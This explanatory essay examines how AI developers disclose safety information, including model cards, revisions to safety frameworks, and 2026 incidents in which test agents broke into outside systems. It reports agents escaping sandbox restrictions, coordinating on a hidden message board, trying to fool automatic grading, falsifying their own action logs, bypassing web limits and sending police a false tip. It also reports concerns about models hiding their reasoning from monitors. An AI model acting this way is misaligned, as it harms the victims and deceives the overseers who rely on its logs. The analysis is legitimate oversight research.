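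Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, three weeks after people could first use the model. In the six-page card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". The White House pledge described what a report should contain but set no deadline. Google was still calling the model a "preview", although it was already offering it to US college students.

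Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the card might be thin because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had finished them and decided to withhold the results until the full release. As in Dye's theory, outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

A later version of the card ran to 17 pages, eight of them on dangerous capabilities, according to a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had 122 pages. Google published a longer report in late June, but 60 British lawmakers still signed an open letter in August accusing it of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that the lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed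 from the day the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model, something it had declined to confirm in April.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". It did publish a report on its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which did better on many benchmarks. When CyberScoop asked about the policy for its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI pointed to a 2023 post in which it gave priority for safety testing only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The first White House commitments used the same words. Read literally, those words cover only a model that beats every other model, and leave out a slightly weaker one that many more people may use.

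SplxAI, a company that sells safety testing, ran its own tests on GPT-4.1. It set up a chatbot as a financial adviser with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to wander off topic or allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI had written the rules for GPT-4o, and the new model did better after researchers spent four or five hours rewriting them. The result is therefore better evidence of the risk of switching models than of any serious danger from GPT-4.1, but it would have been useful to a business planning to switch.

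xAI gave no explanation at all. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and did not answer questions about whether one existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found. xAI had not joined the White House commitments but had signed the ones in Seoul. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

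Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks publicly called the omission "reckless", and Futurism quoted OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak calling xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Both work for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but it was fair of Marks to ask which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

xAI published its first model card in August, along with a safety framework. Its stated limit for misalignment was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the critic objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

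### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider set of promises. It turns the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores the 16 companies that had signed, using only what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately, agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest by discussion with colleagues.

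The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which customers want to know. Even OpenAI failed the questions on reporting its models' limitations and appropriate uses, both of which the commitments specifically mentioned.

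Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, and the 11 that had published nothing about it scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. They report that three companies had the highest score, two out of three points, so the remaining two can have earned only one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report faults, with an average of 34%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government.

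A low score is weak evidence of a broken promise, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company may protect its weights well and have good reason not to publish the details. High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking partly because half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The scores also can't show whether a company did anything it would not have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part of it.

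Google's score of 77% was based on evidence up to three months before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Its past record was evidently a poor guide to how it would handle its next important model.

### Fuller documents, weaker promises

By mid-2026, the leading developers were publishing a good deal about their new models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. On sharing information, Anthropic earned a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a B−, and xAI earned a D. The reviewers found no data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research. Five companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so these documents were no longer purely voluntary.

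Mistral and Zhipu both promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but two years later the reviewers were still asking each of them for a full one. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safeguards. This doesn't explain why Mistral could not publish the framework it had promised, though it may be a fair complaint about the grades.

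The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. The grades are partly a matter of opinion, but anyone can check whether a company changed its text by comparing the old and new versions.

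### Counting the changes that companies do not mention

Few people will compare a revised framework with the version it replaced, because the frameworks are long and companies revise them often. Most readers rely on the company's summary of what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much those summaries leave out.

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks, and Zhu collected every public version he could find. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions, and he traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. He defined a commitment as any statement that the company would, might or already did follow some practice. He recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each commitment, or moved it to another document.

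A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about the change.

Meta, for example, said that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counted the change as announced. Microsoft used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It said it was "adjusting the update cadence" but did not say in which direction, so Zhu counted the change as partially announced. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models, but the new version of its framework left only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of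 the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this, so the change counted as silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Partial announcements count as silent in the strict version but not in the lenient one. Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate is (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

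| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Weakened or removed, among existing commitments that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
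| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu therefore could not calculate a rate for xAI, so the headline figures exclude the least forthcoming company. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%. One of those changes replaced the MASK limit with general language about acceptable risk.

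Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them out of the framework. Companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so a framework could grow longer while many of its older promises became weaker.

Under the strict standard, which counts vague mentions as silence, companies were silent about 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. Under the lenient standard, which counts only changes they didn't mention at all, the figures are 33% and 30%, which are too close to mean much. Companies therefore omitted both kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to be vague when they mentioned a weakening. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had referred to progress speeding up "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened"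 its definitions, but the new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number.

Longer explanations did not solve the problem. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about 14,000 words long and had a strict rate of 67%. Google DeepMind's account of its version 3.1 listed six separate changes in 358 words and had a strict rate of 48%. Companies that listed more individual changes tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

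Some changes came without a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework, deleting the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covered. After that, it applied only to models that exceeded the most capable ones available, and no longer to ones that equalled them.

### What a marked-up copy adds

Anthropic has often published a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked. To test how much this helps, Zhu traced 61 commitments across the change from version 3.0 to version 3.1 in April 2026, which was separate from the 12 main comparisons. Fifty-six commitments stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. The redline showed all five material changes.

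He then read only Anthropic's written summaries, without the redline. On that basis, two of the five changes counted as silent under the strict standard, and one under the lenient standard. One of the two was a change in how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, which the summary mentioned without giving its direction. The summaries did not mention the other, a change to the test for when a risk report must cover a model that only staff can use.

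A redline also has drawbacks. This one contained 15 blocks of edits, six of them trivial, and readers had to work out which of the others mattered. For two of the changes, it didn't show whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu therefore proposes a duty to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. California and EU laws require companies to explain a revision, but a company can explain its reasons without listing every change.

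A duty to list material changes to a framework would add little work for a company, because the people revising it already have both versions. But they would have to decide which changes were material, and outsiders might disagree. A redline published with the list would show readers which changes the company had judged immaterial. The old versions also need to stay online. Anthropic lists the changes to a separate framework it wrote to comply with the new laws, but it has taken down the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against them.

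### How far to trust the 64%

Zhu was the only person who coded the commitments. Anthropic's Claude did the first pass, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases under rules he had written. Claude models also did all the later checks. Anthropic is one of the developers in the study, so a second human reader, or at least a model from another company, would have tested the coding better.

The coders agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the company had announced it. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether to call a change announced or partially announced. The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu rechecked his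 coding, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a company rewrites a paragraph containing three promises and describes the change in one vague sentence, that counts as three unannounced changes. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The comparison between weakened and strengthened commitments includes only 54 strengthened ones, two of them in OpenAI's revision and four in Anthropic's version 3.0.

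The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but only very large errors would overturn the finding that companies' summaries leave out a great deal. Zhu says that an omission does not prove concealment. The people who write a summary may describe the ideas they were working on and forget the details. He also had no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether banks or drug companies would do any better.

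### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, said the company would pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. By October 2024, Anthropic had dropped part of that promise. Version 2.0 said that if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. In May 2025 a forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused Anthropic of dropping another promise from the 2023 policy.

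Anthropic was much more open about the change on February 24, 2026, and gave three reasons for writing version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). First, its tests could no longer show that some risks were low, but could not show that they were high either, so crossing a threshold did little to persuade governments or rivals to act. Second, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

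Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview that Futurism quoted that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it has moved stronger security against theft by governments from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. It will still delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it keeps a significant lead. Because several companies are close together at the frontier, those conditions may never be met.

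In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. It called the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and would grade its own progress on them.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although people could easily have seen it as "binding ourselves to the mast". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traced the exception that made this possible. In 2023 it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic did little to correct people who thought its commitment to pause was unconditional.

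Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now gave no weight to any AI lab's safety commitments.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to favor it. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause under the old policy. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. The old thresholds also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An overseer may learn more from a company that can report bad results without having to stop work.

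That is a reasonable argument for removing the pause, but it works less well for some of the other changes. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had controlled the risks. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could fit two years of past AI progress into one. Writing down an argument does not require rivals to cooperate, so Anthropic could have kept this promise on its own.

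Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy Anthropic's retreat without adding new reports. Some companies had already made similar changes. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI might release a model posing a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and Google DeepMind began to consider competitors' models that September. After Anthropic's rewrite, Meta dropped its "Do not release" rule in April 2026, but Google DeepMind's revision ten days later strengthened more commitments than it weakened. The timing does not show that Anthropic caused either change.

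### What a promise is worth if the company can withdraw it

The old policy did affect what Anthropic built. The company says the need to comply pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. These are Anthropic's claims about its own policy, but the filters exist and other developers have built similar ones. This suggests that a published promise can lead a developer to do safety work when the burden is manageable.

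A published promise also lets outsiders see when a company retreats from it. Without the 2023 text, nobody could have shown in 2026 that Anthropic had changed its position, and its critics would have had far less evidence. Anthropic also changed the policy before reaching the levels where the strictest rules would have applied, so people had some time to object. They would have had more if the company had published the new version as a draft and waited a few months before adopting it.

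Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point about GPT-4.1. He thought it was better for a company to remove a commitment than to break it, as long as the company was clear about the removal.

But making changes easier to see may not make companies keep their promises. Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $100 million, withdrawing it openly would cost $20 million in lost trust, and getting caught breaking it quietly would cost $50 million. If outsiders catch a third of quiet breaches, a quiet breach costs about $17 million on average and is the cheapest choice. If redlines and lists of changes let outsiders catch every breach, a quiet breach costs $50 million, so the company does better to withdraw the promise openly. Outsiders then know about the change, but withdrawing is still $80 million cheaper than keeping the promise.

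The company would keep the promise only if openly withdrawing it cost more than $100 million. The threat of bad publicity might be enough to enforce an inexpensive promise, such as publishing a model card on time, but it is unlikely to enforce a pause that could lose a frontier developer its position in the market. A regulator or a group of large customers could make withdrawal more expensive, but Anthropic did not need permission from either to rewrite its policy.

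## The 2026 agent incidents: how companies disclosed bad news

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, often without a person checking each step. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and some of Anthropic's also misused real websites. A company can choose when to publish a model card or a new safety framework, but it may learn about an incident late or from someone else. California and the EU set deadlines for reporting some serious incidents to officials, but the companies largely decided how much to tell the public.

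### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first public account came from the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network over a weekend. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

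Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, 2026. OpenAI had been testing how well they could break into software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had tried to block the agents from reaching the internet and each other, but they got around both restrictions. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had affected its data. On July 19, an alert about odd activity on its own network led OpenAI to investigate. It connected that activity to the intrusion on July 20, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

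That was quick, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter quiet because Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

The first announcement also left a lot out. A week later OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services. In a 37-page report published on August 26, it admitted that its staff had missed earlier warnings. In late May one team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. They fixed the flaw they knew about, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July problem did not realise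 that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

The public waited five weeks after the first announcement to learn that OpenAI might have prevented the break-in. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not published the instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI also referred to one affected company only as "Organization 1".

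OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the agents were after the test's answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and mostly wanted to know how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it.

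Some agents had altered the records of their own actions. The researchers found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, which is a problem for outsiders who have to rely on a developer's logs. OpenAI set the scope of the review and could remove non-public information, though the researchers wrote that, apart from what they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The scope excluded both the incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May.

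### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. Anthropic began contacting the three organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

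Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's, because the victims in Anthropic's case might otherwise never have found out. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and hiding a known break-in from investors would have been legally risky.

The first review missed some of the relevant transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic later disclosed another break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic also came to judge its models more harshly. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On September 9 it called Claude's actions "misaligned", though narrow in scope. Claude Mythos 5 went ahead with an attack even after Anthropic had changed one transcript to include stronger signs that the situation was real.

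### The October report and the police tip

On October 9, Anthropic published an account of less serious behaviour, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of action: running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and avoiding limits on Claude's own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

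Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the recipient of a false homicide tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that an Anthropic model had sent the tip through a site that collects information on open cases. A filter marked it as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

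An Anthropic AI sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip on July 18. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reported that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, and the public found out two days later. Fortune reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

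Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time. If the company took more than two months to find the tip, it knew about it for at most 19 days before telling the police. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened the wait by less than a quarter. The tip did little harm, but a more convincing one might have led detectives to suspect an innocent person, and they would not have known that a machine had written it.

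| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the company told those affected | When the public learned | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | Missed warnings, until August 26; one company's name |
| Claude's first three break-ins | From April | Anthropic, by July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 | Victims' names; a fourth break-in, until September |
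| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic, more than two months later | October 7 | October 9 | What the tip claimed, still unclear on October 10 |
| Other actions in the October report | Various evaluations and internal uses | Anthropic | By October 9 | October 9 | Organisations' names and some details |

### Questions from Brussels

Before OpenAI published its full report, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had also paused some work and delayed its next model, Astra.

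In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It had already read their voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office could work out what to ask from the public reports, but it needed legal powers to demand the information they left out.

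Those powers may not cover tests on models before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption applies to such tests. If they are right, the Act has a large gap, because several of the models that broke into other organisations' systems were not available to customers.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December, though the decision might slip into January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company of Anthropic's size, that could exceed a billion dollars. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to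 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Should candour be punished?

The Commission might never have heard of Anthropic's break-ins if the company had not disclosed them. If regulators act on such disclosures, other developers could decide to say less or to avoid searching their old records. But if regulators ignore them, a company can publish a frank report, promise to do better and carry on as before. Outsiders would know more but still could not make the company change course.

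Even independent reviewers feel this pressure. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but readers of a report on a serious break-in would probably not expect the reviewers to worry about whether the company would invite them back.

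Disclosure can lead to changes even if nobody punishes the company. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records within two days, and two organisations then learned about intrusions they had missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a system the company built to watch tests in real time and stop a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. No regulator had to order any of this. However, a company can reverse its own precautions when they become inconvenient, and internet access is useful for realistic tests.

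Punishment discourages disclosure less when companies expect silence to cost them more. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and hiding one costs $40 million if someone else exposes it. Reporting is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is above 25%. OpenAI faced near-certain exposure over the Hugging Face incident, while exposure was much less likely for Anthropic. Raising the cost of being caught to $100 million would lower the threshold to 10% without punishing honest companies more.

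But a penalty for concealment doesn't apply to a company that never looked for incidents, because it has nothing to conceal. Regulators would also have to penalise poor monitoring, and to do that they need to know what a company monitors.

Legal trouble does not seem to have stopped Anthropic from publishing reports so far. It published its September and October reports after Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI. Formal EU cases against Anthropic itself would be a harder test, though if it then published fewer reports, the drop would be difficult to interpret.

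### Few incidents or little searching

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. One searches its records carefully and reports nine, while the other waits for complaints and reports two. The second developer looks safer to anyone counting announcements, and it will probably have less trouble with regulators. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that had only two incidents, just as they can't distinguish an untested model from one whose developer hid bad test results.

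The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. These cases show that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated, but like any public count, they can't show how common such behaviour is or which company's agents are worst.

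Outsiders occasionally find an incident themselves. On September 4, nine days after OpenAI's long report, a group called Nightingale Collective described how AI agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The group had found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Anyone could have found these posts because the wiki was public, but most agents leave their records on the developer's own computers.

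Anthropic's July report stated how many runs the company had searched, which gives readers one way to judge its effort. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A company that reports no incidents would be more believable if it also said how many runs it had searched and how. That would not prove there were no incidents, since Anthropic's own search missed a batch of transcripts, but it would be much more useful than saying nothing.

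### What aviation does about this

Aviation has an answer to part of the dilemma. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly hit the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead.

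NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on their record. Even when a pilot has immunity, the FAA can still record the violation.

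A similar arrangement for AI would suit most of the cases in Anthropic's October report, which resemble near misses. It would not have protected OpenAI from an investigation over the Hugging Face incident, which was closer to an accident and had a victim. Aviation investigates accidents publicly and keeps the confidential channel for smaller mistakes. AI regulators could make the same distinction, which would give companies less reason to hide near misses while still making them answer for serious harm.

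The comparison with aviation is weaker on detection. Radar and flight recorders can reveal a pilot's mistake whether or not the pilot reports it, so the offer of immunity gives pilots a reason to report. An AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about its internal tests. If nobody else is likely to discover an incident, a promise of leniency gives the company little reason to report it.

Anonymity would also be harder. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a detailed description of an incident could easily reveal which developer was involved. NASA doesn't need a pilot's permission to do its job, whereas METR depends on developers for access. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't be used to work out how often something happens, so a confidential channel wouldn't establish how common AI incidents are.

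The NASA system fits individual employees better than companies. A pilot gains little from an accidental mistake, but a developer may save time or money by testing carelessly, so blanket immunity for the company would be hard to justify. An engineer who notices something odd is in a similar position to a pilot. NASA passes reports of urgent hazards to people who can fix them. If a similar body had told OpenAI's leaders in early June what one of their teams had seen in late May, the leaders would have had about five weeks to act before the agents reached Hugging Face.

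## Anthropic's risk reports and what METR found when it checked them

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It had written a trial version in October 2025. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has checked all or part of four such reports, using evidence the public could not see.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion every time. It thought the argument for that conclusion was fairly good in October 2025 and much worse a year later.

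| METR's review | What Anthropic claimed | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Strong enough, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research | Agreed | Inadequate |
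| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment, as of July | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, as of July | Agreed | Models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

### The trial report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its safety framework. The report covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help to cause a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might hide flaws in code, corrupt its successor's training data, or copy itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic considered nine such routes to catastrophe and thought the risk from each was small.

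It gave three general reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR saw much more than the public did. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the report's full text, a draft of its own internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also interviewed staff and asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

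The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Developers look for bad intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself while it works. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on a bad goal with almost no reasoning and without writing the goal down, especially if training had put pressure on what the notes contained. METR considered this unlikely and did not think the possibility made the overall risk significant. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4 was easy to trick with planted instructions, which suggested that it could not carry out complex plans. METR considered this nearly worthless as evidence because it saw little connection between the two.

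Anthropic redacted fairly little from the public version, mostly details of how it trained its models, and marked each redaction. METR agreed that competition and the risk of misuse justified the redactions. Only two affected METR's own judgement: an estimate of how much Anthropic had scaled up computing for Opus 4, and details of how version 4.1 differed from version 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note telling readers about this evidence.

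The review also improved the report before it was published. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic must have dealt with at least half of the original significant issues, and possibly more, since some of the issues in the final version were new.

### A missing answer counted as a no

METR's next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident of this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

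Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the first under its new policy, had a section on automated research. It covered the risk that a model able to do research without people could speed up work in a dangerous field, including AI itself. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6.

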